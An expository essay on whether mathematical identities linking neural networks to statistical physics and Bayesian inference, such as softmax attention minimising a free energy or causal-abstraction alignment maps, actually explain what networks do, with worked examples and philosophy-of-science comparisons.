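# When a mathematical identity with physics or Bayesian theory shows what a neural network is doing

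## What are these identities, and what claims are built on them?

Several of the equations that describe artificial neural networks also appear in statistical physics and in Bayesian statistics, the theory of how to revise probabilities as evidence comes in. The formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities also gives the probability of finding a molecule in a state of a given energy. Engineers train some networks by minimising a quantity that has the same form as free energy in thermodynamics. Researchers have proved many such correspondences and have often concluded from them that a network "minimises free energy", "performs Bayesian inference" or "undergoes a phase transition".

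A *formal identity* is a proof that two expressions are equal, or that two systems obey the same equations, whatever the symbols stand for. An equation about molecules stays correct when its symbols stand for the words in a vocabulary, but it no longer describes molecules, and someone has to explain what it describes instead.

There is a lot of work of this kind. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) follows "free-energy-like" quantities through five fields, including machine learning, and credits the connections with practical algorithms. *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026) introduces newcomers to the methods of statistical physics for analysing networks. Shared mathematics can clearly be useful, but it is harder to say which statements about a network a given proof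 supports. The most direct way to find out is to ask what observation would have shown the statement to be false.

### Softmax and the Gibbs distribution

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by repeating a simple operation many times. It multiplies the numbers by fixed factors, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training sets these factors, which are called the network's *weights*. The intermediate results are its *activations*, and they change with every input. The network's final output is one *score* for each possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the words, or fragments of words, that could come next.

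Training lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weight a little that way. The *learning rate* controls how far the weight moves.

The *softmax* function turns scores, which can be negative and need not add up to 1, into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The scores can first be divided by a *temperature* T, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. At T = 10 the same scores give 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, while at T = 0.5 the top answer gets 0.867.

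In physics, the softmax is known as the *Gibbs distribution*, or Boltzmann distribution. A system at temperature T is in state i with probability proportional to e^(−Eᵢ/T), where Eᵢ is the energy of the state, so probability falls exponentially as energy rises. Temperature here is in units of energy, which removes Boltzmann's constant. Setting each energy to minus the score gives the softmax.

The formula also solves an optimisation problem, and many free-energy claims start from that fact. The problem involves the mean energy, U = Σ pᵢEᵢ, where Σ means "add up over all the states", and the *entropy*, S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ (with natural logarithms), which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain the entropy formula by counting. If you drop six balls at random into three equal boxes, there are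 90 ways to get two balls in each box and only one way to get all six in the first. As the number of balls grows, the logarithm of the number of ways, divided by the number of balls, approaches S, so a high-entropy distribution is one that can come about in many ways.

The free energy combines the two:

F = U − T × S

Low energy pulls the probabilities towards the best state. High entropy pulls them apart again, and T sets the exchange rate between the two. To find the distribution with the lowest F, it helps to have a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) of p from g is

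D(p‖g) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/gᵢ)

D is never negative, and it is zero only when p and g are the same. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1. Applying it to x = gᵢ/pᵢ shows that −D is at most Σ(gᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

Now let g be the Gibbs distribution, gᵢ = e^(−Eᵢ/T)/Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Eᵢ = −T log gᵢ − T log Z. Put that into F for an arbitrary distribution p, and the terms collect into

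F(p) = T × D(p‖g) − T log Z

The last term does not depend on p, so F is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals g. The softmax is therefore the only distribution that minimises mean energy minus temperature times entropy, and the minimum is −T log Z.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 the energies are −2, −1 and 0. At temperature 1:

| Distribution | Mean energy | Entropy | Free energy |
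|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | −1.575 | 0.832 | −2.408 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −1.000 | 1.099 | −2.099 |
| All on the top score (1, 0, 0) | −2.000 | 0 | −2.000 |

The uniform distribution's free energy is 0.309 above the minimum, which is exactly its KL divergence from the softmax. Putting all the probability on the lowest-energy option gives a slightly higher free energy still, because at this temperature the loss of entropy outweighs the reduction in energy.

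For a physical system, F is the *thermodynamic free energy*, in the form named after Hermann von Helmholtz. It is the part of the system's energy that can do work at constant temperature and volume, and this can be checked with a piston. Gottwald and Braun explain that if all the molecules in a box move to the left, their motion can drive a turbine, but if the same energy takes the form of random motion, only some of it can become work. The derivation above used only a list of numbers and a positive T, with no reference to turbines, molecules or joules.

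### Variational free energy

A second quantity with the same name comes from statistics. In an example from Gottwald and Braun, with numbers added here, a farmer wants to know whether the soil in a field is good. Before the harvest, she gives good soil a probability of 0.5, which is her *prior*. She also believes that a high yield has probability 0.9 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil. The yield turns out to be high. Multiplying the prior probability of each soil type by the probability of a high yield on that soil gives 0.45 for good soil and 0.15 for poor soil. Their sum, 0.60, is the *evidence*, the probability of the observed yield under her model. Dividing each product by the evidence gives the *posterior*, 0.75 for good soil and 0.25 for poor soil, which is what she should now believe according to Bayes' rule. The negative natural logarithm of the evidence, here 0.511, is the *surprise*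 of the data.

With two kinds of soil the division is trivial. With hundreds of unknowns the sum can have more terms than any computer could add. Statisticians then start from a guessed distribution q over the unknowns z and improve it step by step, by lowering the *variational free energy*:

F(q) = Σ q(z) log[q(z)/p(x, z)]

Here p(x, z) is the model's joint probability of the data x and the unknowns z, such as the farmer's 0.45 and 0.15. That joint probability equals the posterior times the evidence, so the formula splits:

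F(q) = D(q‖posterior) − log(evidence)

The second term is the surprise, which does not depend on q. Since the divergence is never negative, variational free energy is at least as large as the surprise, and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. If the farmer ignores the harvest and keeps q at 0.5 and 0.5, her variational free energy is 0.655, the sum of a divergence of 0.144 and the surprise of 0.511. The method lowers F to move q towards the posterior without having to compute the posterior.

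The algebra is the same as in the softmax derivation. If the "energy" of each z is −log p(x, z) and the temperature is 1, then F(q) is mean energy minus entropy, Z is the evidence, and the Gibbs distribution is the posterior. Variational free energy depends on the data, the model and the guess, and it is not a physical energy measured in joules. If the farmer raises the probability she gives to a high yield on poor soil from 0.3 to 0.4, the surprise falls from 0.511 to 0.431, although nothing in the field has changed. By contrast, the free energy of a gas in a box doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions, apart from the usual choice of a zero point.

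Gottwald and Braun go further and argue that variational free energy is best understood as an error measure. They compare saying that a distribution q minimises it to saying that a number minimises the squared distance to some target. Other error measures would have the same minimum. Learning that q minimises free energy therefore amounts to learning that q equals the posterior, and the word "energy" adds nothing.

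### Where the name came from

Helmholtz presented his free energy in 1882, and J. Willard Gibbs gave the exponential distribution its textbook form in 1902. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the same distribution without using any physics. He argued that one should adopt the distribution with the most entropy among those that agree with a measured average, because any other would build in assumptions for which there is no evidence. According to the commentary *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he showed that the entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs and the entropy of Claude Shannon's information theory follow from the same logic. In 1972 Richard Feynman used free energy to approximate systems too complicated to solve. He replaced such a system with a simpler one, which he adjusted to bring its free-energy bound as low as possible. Andrews (2021) observes in *The math is not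 the territory* that Feynman's quantity was still the Helmholtz free energy of a physical system, but that both the free energy and the distribution it helped to approximate became purely statistical when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp took the method into machine learning in 1993.

An early example of this borrowing is *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, in which Hinton and Zemel studied a network that compresses an image into a code and then reconstructs the image from the code. They imagined a sender who must transmit the image in as few bits as possible, and defined the "energy" of a code as the bits needed to send it plus the bits needed to correct the reconstruction. If two codes have equal energy, the sender can use the choice between them to convey one bit of another message without sending extra bits. In general, the number of bits saved equals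 the entropy of the choice. The net message length is therefore mean energy minus entropy, which Hinton and Zemel noted "has exactly the form of Helmholtz free energy". Choosing codes according to the Gibbs distribution minimizes this length. For the simplest version of their network, that distribution is also the Bayesian posterior over codes.

For richer codes the Gibbs distribution takes too much computation, so they trained the network on the free energy of an easier distribution, which gives an upper limit on the true code length. After training on 200 images of simple curves, a network with four groups of six code units needed about 25 bits for each new image of the same kind, whereas a network with 24 units in a single group needed 40. This reduction does not depend on thinking of bits as energy. Neal and Hinton, in *A View of the EM Algorithm that Justifies Incremental, Sparse, and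 Other Variants*, more cautiously described a standard method of fitting models with missing data as maximising a function that "resembles negative free energy". This view made it easy for them to justify a new, incremental version of the method.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied the formula to brains and then to living things in general. By then, several people had written it in different notation. *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019) is a tutorial that matches Friston's symbols with those of his predecessors, with glossaries and warnings about letters that have two meanings.

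### Four meanings of "this network minimises free energy"

Somebody who writes that a network minimises free energy may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

The sentence may be a *redescription*, a restatement of known facts in other vocabulary with no new consequence that anyone could check. If the network ends in a softmax, the derivation above is enough to show that its output probabilities minimise F. But the derivation holds wherever the scores come from, so a network with random weights minimises free energy just as exactly as a well-trained one. Nor does anything in the network search for the minimum. It exponentiates and divides once, and "minimises" describes the result of that arithmetic. A redescription becomes misleading when its certainty is treated as support for other claims presented with it. *Latent Object Permanence* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026)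 proves the softmax result in a few lines and connects it to a proposal that large language models pass from a "liquid" to a "solid" phase about 42% of the way through their layers. The proof would hold whether or not the proposal is right, so it is not evidence for the proposal.

It may instead be a *prediction* that some quantity in the network will behave as the theory requires, when it might have behaved otherwise. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) makes such a prediction about training. With a fixed learning rate, SGD often lowers the loss only to a plateau, where the weights keep jittering. Higher learning rates give higher plateaus. The hypothesis is that the jittering weights settle into a distribution that minimises U − T × S, where U is now the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T is a temperature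 that rises with the learning rate.

To test it, they trained small image classifiers at many fixed learning rates, for 1.6 million steps each, and estimated loss and entropy on each plateau. They had no independent measure of the temperature T. For each learning rate, they looked for a value of T that would put the minimum of the free energy at that learning rate and no other, so the fit was guaranteed wherever such a T existed. The test could still fail if no such T existed across a wide range of learning rates, or if T did not rise steadily. Both conditions amount to requiring that loss climb more and more steeply as entropy grows. It did so in the networks too small to memorise their training data, after the researchers had smoothed the curves and excluded the learning rates at which training had not converged or entropy had stopped growing. This is a real but fairly weak test, because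 it compares each plateau only with the plateaus at other learning rates, and not with all the distributions that the weights could have had.

Larger networks, with enough weights to fit every training example, behaved differently at low learning rates. Loss and entropy kept falling together and never reached a plateau, so the procedure for measuring temperature did not apply. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead measured the ratio of the two declines during training, found that it shrank towards zero, and concluded that the temperature had dropped to zero. They also explained the result without thermodynamics. When a network can fit every example perfectly, the gradients from all the batches vanish at the optimum, and so does the noise. This explanation is sensible, but inferring the temperature from the data leaves researchers a lot of freedom in interpreting results, and here they applied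 a hypothesis about settled networks to a network that never settled.

A formula that fixes the temperature beforehand leaves much less room to adjust it to fit the results. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) defines temperature, pressure and volume so that the corresponding free energy is lowest in the settled state. Under the theorem's assumptions, the minimisation therefore follows from the definitions. But for weights of fixed overall length, the theorem also sets the temperature equal to half the effective learning rate times the strength of the gradient noise. If the learning rate doubles while the noise stays constant, a separate measurement of temperature, based on loss and entropy, should double too. If it doesn't, at least one of the assumptions fails for that network.

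A *mechanistic* claim is that parts of the system carry out the steps in the theory, so that changing a part changes the matching step. Gottwald and Braun distinguish "as if" models, which only describe how an agent behaves, from process models, which are meant to describe what happens inside it. A mechanistic reading of Hinton and Zemel's network is correct because they built one set of weights to compute the distribution over codes and another to define the energies, and made training follow the slope of F. In a network trained for another purpose, researchers have to find the parts. Suppose a network does the farmer's job, and a researcher believes that one activation encodes the prior for good soil. If she is right, changing that activation to represent 0.2 instead of 0.5 should make the network respond to a high yield by reporting 0.43 for good soil instead of 0.75. Any other answer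 counts against the claim, however well the unmodified network matched Bayes' rule. That match is weak support for the claim, since a lookup table of past answers could match just as well.

Finally, the sentence may state a *norm*. A normative claim says that a system ought to meet some standard, so that departures count as errors. These are errors in the sense that a calculator is wrong if it gives 5 for 2 + 2, not moral failings. Data alone cannot establish a normative claim, because someone who holds a network to Bayes' rule will treat a departure from the posterior as the network's mistake and keep the rule. Supporting the claim requires an argument that this standard, with this model and this prior, suits the task.

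Whether a system's choices count as errors can depend on the standard used to judge them. Suppose three options have values 2, 1 and 0, and a system picks the first 66.5% of the time, the second 24.5% and the third 9%. Classical decision theory requires the best option every time, so by that standard about a third of the system's choices are errors. Gottwald and Braun describe another standard, for agents with a limited capacity to process information, which is to maximise average value minus a penalty for departing from one's starting probabilities. If those probabilities were even and the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1, the best possible behaviour is to choose with softmax probabilities. These are the system's probabilities, so by this standard it makes no errors. The record of its choices is the same under both standards, so deciding between them requires knowing whether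 the system's capacity to process information is really limited and whether the KL divergence is the right measure of how much of it is used, which Gottwald and Braun themselves list among the critical issues for their framework.

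## How can a statement that is true by mathematics explain anything?

The people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could walk through the town and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Nobody had managed it, and in the 1730s the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number (five, three, three and three), so the walk was impossible.

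Walking around Königsberg could not refute Euler's theorem. If someone reported a successful walk, we should conclude that she had missed a bridge or that the town had built a new one. But anyone with a map can check whether Königsberg meets the theorem's conditions. Together, the theorem and the map explain why every attempt failed. From them we can also predict that an eighth bridge between two of the places with three bridges would make the walk possible.

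The theorem that softmax probabilities minimise free energy is as certain as Euler's. But every network that ends in a softmax meets its conditions, so we don't need to check anything else about the network, whereas applying Euler's theorem requires checking a map.

### The same equations for molecules and fish

The equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra grew out of chemistry. In 1910 Lotka published a model of reactions in which a substance helps to make more of itself, and he later developed it into the form that became famous:

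dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and a, b, c and m are fixed positive numbers. In the chemical interpretation, x is the concentration of a substance that copies itself from a plentiful raw material, and y is the concentration of a second substance that copies itself by using up the first and breaks down at a steady rate.

After the First World War, the biologist Umberto D'Ancona noticed that predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic and their prey scarcer while the war had almost stopped fishing there. In 1926 Volterra explained this with the same equations, reading x as the number of prey and y as the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate a and predators die at rate m. Encounters between them reduce the prey at rate bxy and increase the predators at rate cxy. Neither number changes when x = m/c and y = a/b. The populations usually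 circle around these values, and their averages over a full cycle equal them.

Fishing at rate f removes both kinds of fish, so it lowers a to a − f and raises m to m + f. With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.02 and m = 0.5, the averages without fishing are 25 prey and 10 predators. Fishing at a rate of 0.2 changes them to 35 prey and 8 predators. Stopping fishing reverses these changes and so helps the predators, as D'Ancona had found.

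Andrews uses this history to separate a model's *structure*, the bare equations, from its *construal*, the interpretation of what the symbols refer to in the world. The structure alone makes no prediction about the Adriatic. A count of fish can refute the claim that x and y represent prey and predators that behave as the equations require, but not the equations themselves.

When equations are reused for a new subject, part of the old construal can also carry over unnoticed. The term xy suits a well-stirred flask, where molecules meet at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations. Applied to fish, the same term means that predators and prey mix like molecules, with no shoals or hiding places. It also means that a predator surrounded by twice as many prey eats twice as many, however full it is. The equations treat x as continuous, which is harmless when x stands for trillions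 of molecules but allows a fish population to fall to a thousandth of a fish and then recover.

*Reification* is Andrews's term for mistaking a feature of a model for a feature of the world. Andrews thinks this is especially likely when a model has passed through several fields. For example, statisticians "anneal" a model by raising and lowering its "temperature" to help it escape a poor solution, though no physical heat is involved. The same caution applies to the Hopfield network, a model of memory that uses equations originally developed for magnets, and to Friston's free energy principle, which Andrews considers a structure with no content of its own.

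### Two principles that fit every path

Some structures are so flexible that they fit almost anything that happens. In mechanics, the principle of least action comes close to this. To apply it to a thrown ball, physicists take the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, a formula known as the *Lagrangian*, and add it up over the whole flight. The total is the *action*. Among the possible paths with the same start and end, the ball takes the one with the lowest action. (In some other systems the action is only level at the true path, like the ground at a mountain pass.)

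Suppose a 1-kilogram ball leaves the hand and comes back two seconds later, and gravity accelerates it at 10 metres per second squared. On a path where the height after t seconds is k × t × (2 − t) metres, the ball rises k metres and the action is (4/3)k² − (40/3)k. Among these paths, the action is lowest at k = 5, so the ball should rise 5 metres, and it does.

Beren Millidge, who has worked on the free energy principle, observes that no experiment could refute least action in general, because someone could presumably find a Lagrangian that gives the least action to whatever path a particle took. Mathematicians do know of some equations of motion that have no ordinary Lagrangian. Millidge also invented a rival, the "Principle of Prime Action", in which particles move so that their action is a prime number. This also fits every trajectory. The ball's action is −33.3, so adding 17.67 to the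 Lagrangian throughout the two seconds brings the action to 2, which is prime. If the ball hovered at hand height instead, its action would be 0, and adding 1 to the Lagrangian would also bring it to 2.

Since neither principle can fail, Millidge compares them by how simply they encode what happens. Least action gives the path of every throw from one short Lagrangian, which contains only the ball's mass and the strength of gravity. Prime action needs a new correction for each throw, and nobody can work it out before seeing the path. To measure the difference, Millidge suggests the *Solomonoff prior*, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the computer program needed to specify it.

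Millidge admits that he has not done the calculation, and nobody could do it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. It is hardly needed here, though, because a principle that requires a new number for each observation is no shorter than a list of the observations. Millidge also asks what else a principle has led to. Prime action has no consequences like those of least action, which Emmy Noether used to prove that every continuous symmetry of a Lagrangian comes with a conserved quantity, so that energy is conserved wherever the laws stay the same over time.

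### The Price equation and natural selection

Evolutionary biology has its own theorem that fits every case. George Price published it in 1970. Suppose that each member of a population has a trait z, such as the depth of its beak, and leaves w offspring. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

A bar, or the letter E, means an average over the parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive when individuals with a high z tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait.

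In a simplified example where each chick has one parent, four birds have beaks 8, 9, 10 and 11 millimetres deep and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 chicks respectively. The average beak depth is 9.5 millimetres, the average number of chicks is 1, and the covariance between beak depth and number of chicks is 10.25 − 9.5 = 0.75. If the chicks have exactly their parents' beaks, the average beak depth rises by 0.75 millimetres. If each chick's beak is 0.2 millimetres shallower than its parent's, the average rises by 0.55 millimetres.

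The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it must be true. It holds whether the birds with deep beaks did better because they could crack tough seeds or a storm killed birds at random and the survivors happened to have deep beaks. It would hold even if z were the number on a ring around each bird's leg. The equation also cannot forecast anything by itself, because it needs the numbers of offspring as input.

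Critics have made a similar objection to natural selection. If "the fittest" means "those that leave the most offspring", then it is true by definition that the fittest leave the most offspring. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientific theories must be refutable, came close to making this objection himself but retracted his view in the late 1970s.

The usual reply, which Susan Mills and John Beatty worked out in 1979, is that fitness is a propensity: the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave, given its build and surroundings. A fit bird can die in a storm without leaving any chicks, just as a fragile glass may never break. On this definition, the claim that fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring is still close to a truth of probability. But biologists have to test the claims that deep beaks crack tough seeds, that birds with deep beaks will leave more chicks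 in a drought, and that chicks inherit the depth of their parents' beaks, because each could be false.

A claim of this kind can also turn Price's equation into a forecast. If chicks inherit on average half of their parents' departure from the population's mean, the average beak size should increase by half of 0.75 millimetres, or 0.375 millimetres. Such forecasts have failed in some wild populations, where a trait was heritable and animals with more of it left more offspring, yet the average did not change. Price's equation still holds there, so the error is in what the biologists assumed about inheritance or about why some animals left more offspring.

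### Newman's objection

Volterra's x stood for prey before anybody compared his equations with the fish catch. If the symbols aren't given a meaning in advance, a claim about structure can lose almost all of its content. Newman (1928) made this objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world.

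Newman explains "same structure" with a map of acquaintances. The map has a dot for each person in a group, and a line joins two dots if those two people know each other. The dots have the same structure as the group, although neither the dots nor the lines resemble what they stand for, because having the same structure depends only on which pairs are related.

Suppose that Anna knows Ben, Ben knows Clara, Clara knows David and David knows Anna, and that no other two of them know each other. Someone claims that four stones on a beach have the same structure as this group. To prove it, he gives each stone one of the four names and defines a relation that holds between two stones exactly when the people with those names know each other. The claim is true, but it would be true of any four objects. If the relation can be anything at all, a claim of shared structure establishes only that there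 are enough objects. *Is Structure Not Enough* points out that, on Russell's view, experiments could therefore discover only how many things the world contains.

Newman shows that we can't fix this by requiring a "real" relation rather than one made up by listing pairs. He takes four events named a, α, β and γ, and looks for a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" meets this condition, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Requiring an "important" relation doesn't help either, because if we know only which things the relations connect, we have no grounds for calling one more important than another.

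Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events happening close together. Once we know what the relation is, the claim that events have a certain structure under it can be false. Newman saw a difficulty with this, since we know closeness only from our own perceptions and would have to extend the idea to atoms.

### Any algorithm in any network

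In the earlier example of a network that does the farmer's job, a researcher said which activation held the prior and predicted what would happen if she changed it. In real networks, a variable is seldom held in one activation, so researchers look for it across many and have to decide how flexible that search can be.

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Suppose a task has four shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. Given circle, circle, star and moon, it finds a match and a mismatch and answers "no". If we replace its result for the first pair with the result from an input that begins with a square and a triangle, it compares two mismatches and answers "yes".

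To test the network, researchers make the same swap in the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair. The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps after which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

An *alignment map* is a reversible function that specifies where each variable is by translating a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for that variable. Researchers make the swap in those coordinates, then translate the result back into activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned the shapes task. The algorithm's variables did not correspond to groups of the network's individual activations, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal them.

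A rotation is a simple, linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

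Roughly, the proof works because the map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Each input produces different activations, so the map can distinguish every input. A swap creates a mixture that no single input would produce, and the map can send that mixture to any activations that yield the algorithm's answer. Without a swap, applying the map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the proof has to assume that the network already solves the task.

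Sutter and colleagues also trained some of these maps, because a proof that they exist does not show that anyone could find them. On the equality task, with lists of numbers in place of shapes, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a small network than in the earlier ones, so the variables seemed easy to find only in the early layers. But with a more flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

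They also tried the maps on a *null model*, a system known to lack the property in question, to see whether the measurement would come out the same without it. The null model was an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible maps still reached over 80% accuracy on a task with two possible answers.

The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names come up again in the same order, and picks the answer accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested it on the Pythia language models, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned, less exactly, with the fully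 trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to master the task around step 3,000 of its training, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's score broadly followed the model's real ability, and was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

These flexible maps also worked on sentences that were not in the training data, so they had not just memorised the training sentences. But their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names. An algorithm that works for any pair of names should not have this problem, so the maps had probably learned something about the particular names used in training.

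The result extends a 1988 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, on a loose enough definition, every ordinary physical object implements every simple computation. Geiger and colleagues recognise the connection and accept the conclusion. By their definition, a network does implement all these algorithms if any map is allowed, because each map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that the maps must be contrived and that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning them. But Sutter and colleagues had that difficulty with only one of the three algorithms for the equality task, which stayed at around 50% with every kind of map.

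Their better point is that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what the system will do with inputs that nobody has tried. A child who solves the shapes task by the algorithm above should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up and down. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others in which finding an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped to predict how a model would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

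Allowing only linear maps would be simpler but could miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that remember a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

Comparisons between networks raise the same difficulty. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), if two networks count as working in the same way whenever *some* choice of variables makes them match, then any two networks with the same outputs will count. We have to choose the variables before comparing the networks, much as Newman required Russell to say which relation he meant. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue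 that an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match the network's activations layer by layer. This rules out a lookup table that only gives the right answers. But somebody still has to translate the explanation's steps into activations, and the problem would return if they could choose that translation freely enough.

### Does an explanation have to match the parts?

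Philosophers of neuroscience had a similar argument about mathematical models of the brain. *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) holds that a model can explain a phenomenon "rather than redescribe" it only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) quotes the full requirement, under which the variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between them correspond to causal relations between the parts. Kaplan has written that matching one variable and one causal dependency can be enough, although more detail makes for a better explanation.

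Ross disagrees about detail. A neuron fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane and potassium then rushes out. Neuroscientists often reduce this to two variables, one for what excites the cell and one for what restores it. Plotted against each other, they trace a loop when the neuron fires. Neurons with different channels can produce the same kind of loop, so a list of one neuron's channels would not explain what these neurons have in common.

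Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, defend this kind of explanation in general. They argue that some models explain because we have an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, not because the models share features with the systems. One well-known example is a crude computer model of a fluid, in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and bounce off one another. Water contains nothing like this grid, but on a large scale the particles flow through a channel as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Physicists say the model and the water belong to the same *universality class*, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences.

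Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, replies that this account may reduce to the one it opposes. The particles and the water both conserve mass and momentum, and perhaps these shared features provide the explanation. He also objects that the account doesn't show why the explanation runs in only one direction. If belonging to the same class were enough, water would explain the grid model just as well as the grid model explains water.

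Whichever side is right about the source of the explanation, the claim that details are irrelevant can be tested. In the fluid model, the large-scale flow did not depend on the size or chemistry of the molecules, but it did depend on the symmetry of the grid. An early version used a square grid and failed because the flow depended on its direction relative to the grid. In 1986 physicists replaced the squares with a hexagonal pattern, and the model produced the correct large-scale flow.

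The two kinds of explanation therefore call for opposite experiments on a neural network. If a term in a theory corresponds to a part of the network, changing that part should change the result as the theory predicts. If the details are irrelevant, the result should stay the same when researchers change the number of activations or the rule each one applies. A formal identity cannot replace either experiment, because it concerns equations already written down, not what the network would do after the change.

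## What does it show that attention minimises a free energy?

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The text enters as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The network keeps a *vector*, or list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds another vector to it. The running total is the token's *residual stream*. Part of what a layer adds comes from its *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another.

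A head multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights to get three shorter vectors, the token's *query*, *key* and *value*. To update "barked" in the text "The dog barked", the head takes the *dot product* of the query for "barked" with the key of every token so far, which means it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries to get a score, then applies a softmax to the scores to get *attention weights* that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the tokens' values with these weights. If the vectors have four entries and the dot products for "dog", "barked" and "The" are 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example, and the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

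The attention weights minimise a free energy because they come from a softmax. Each token's energy is minus the dot product of its key with the query, and the temperature is the square root of the key dimension, which is 2 here.

### Why the result holds for every head

An attention head minimises a free energy wherever its scores come from, even if its three tables contain random numbers. The same is true of the softmax at the end of a network. The identity therefore cannot be used to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

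In fact, any list of probabilities has this form, as long as none of them is zero. The proof takes two lines:

Let pᵢ be the probabilities, and define Eᵢ = −log pᵢ.

Then e^(−Eᵢ) = pᵢ, and these add up to 1, so p is the Gibbs distribution for the energies Eᵢ at temperature 1.

Suppose that 50% of a town's commuters drive, 30% take the train and 20% cycle. If we define the energy of each option as the negative natural logarithm of its share, the energies are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, and these percentages minimise the free energy at a temperature of 1. We learn nothing about commuting from this, because we calculated the energies from the percentages. We could also choose any other temperature, multiply the energies by it and get the same percentages.

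A head computes its energies first and its probabilities afterwards, whereas we worked out the commuters' energies from the answer, but the two directions give almost the same result. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) shows that subtracting the average from a row of scores gives the logarithms of the attention weights minus their own average. The energies therefore contain the same information as the attention weights, apart from a constant that has no effect on the softmax.

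The result also depends on the definition of entropy. In *Thermodynamic Isomorphism of Transformers*, Kim (2026) starts from the success of softmax attention and works backwards to a Lagrangian that would produce it. Kim acknowledges that a different definition of entropy would lead to a different formula, so the derivation cannot explain why transformers use softmax.

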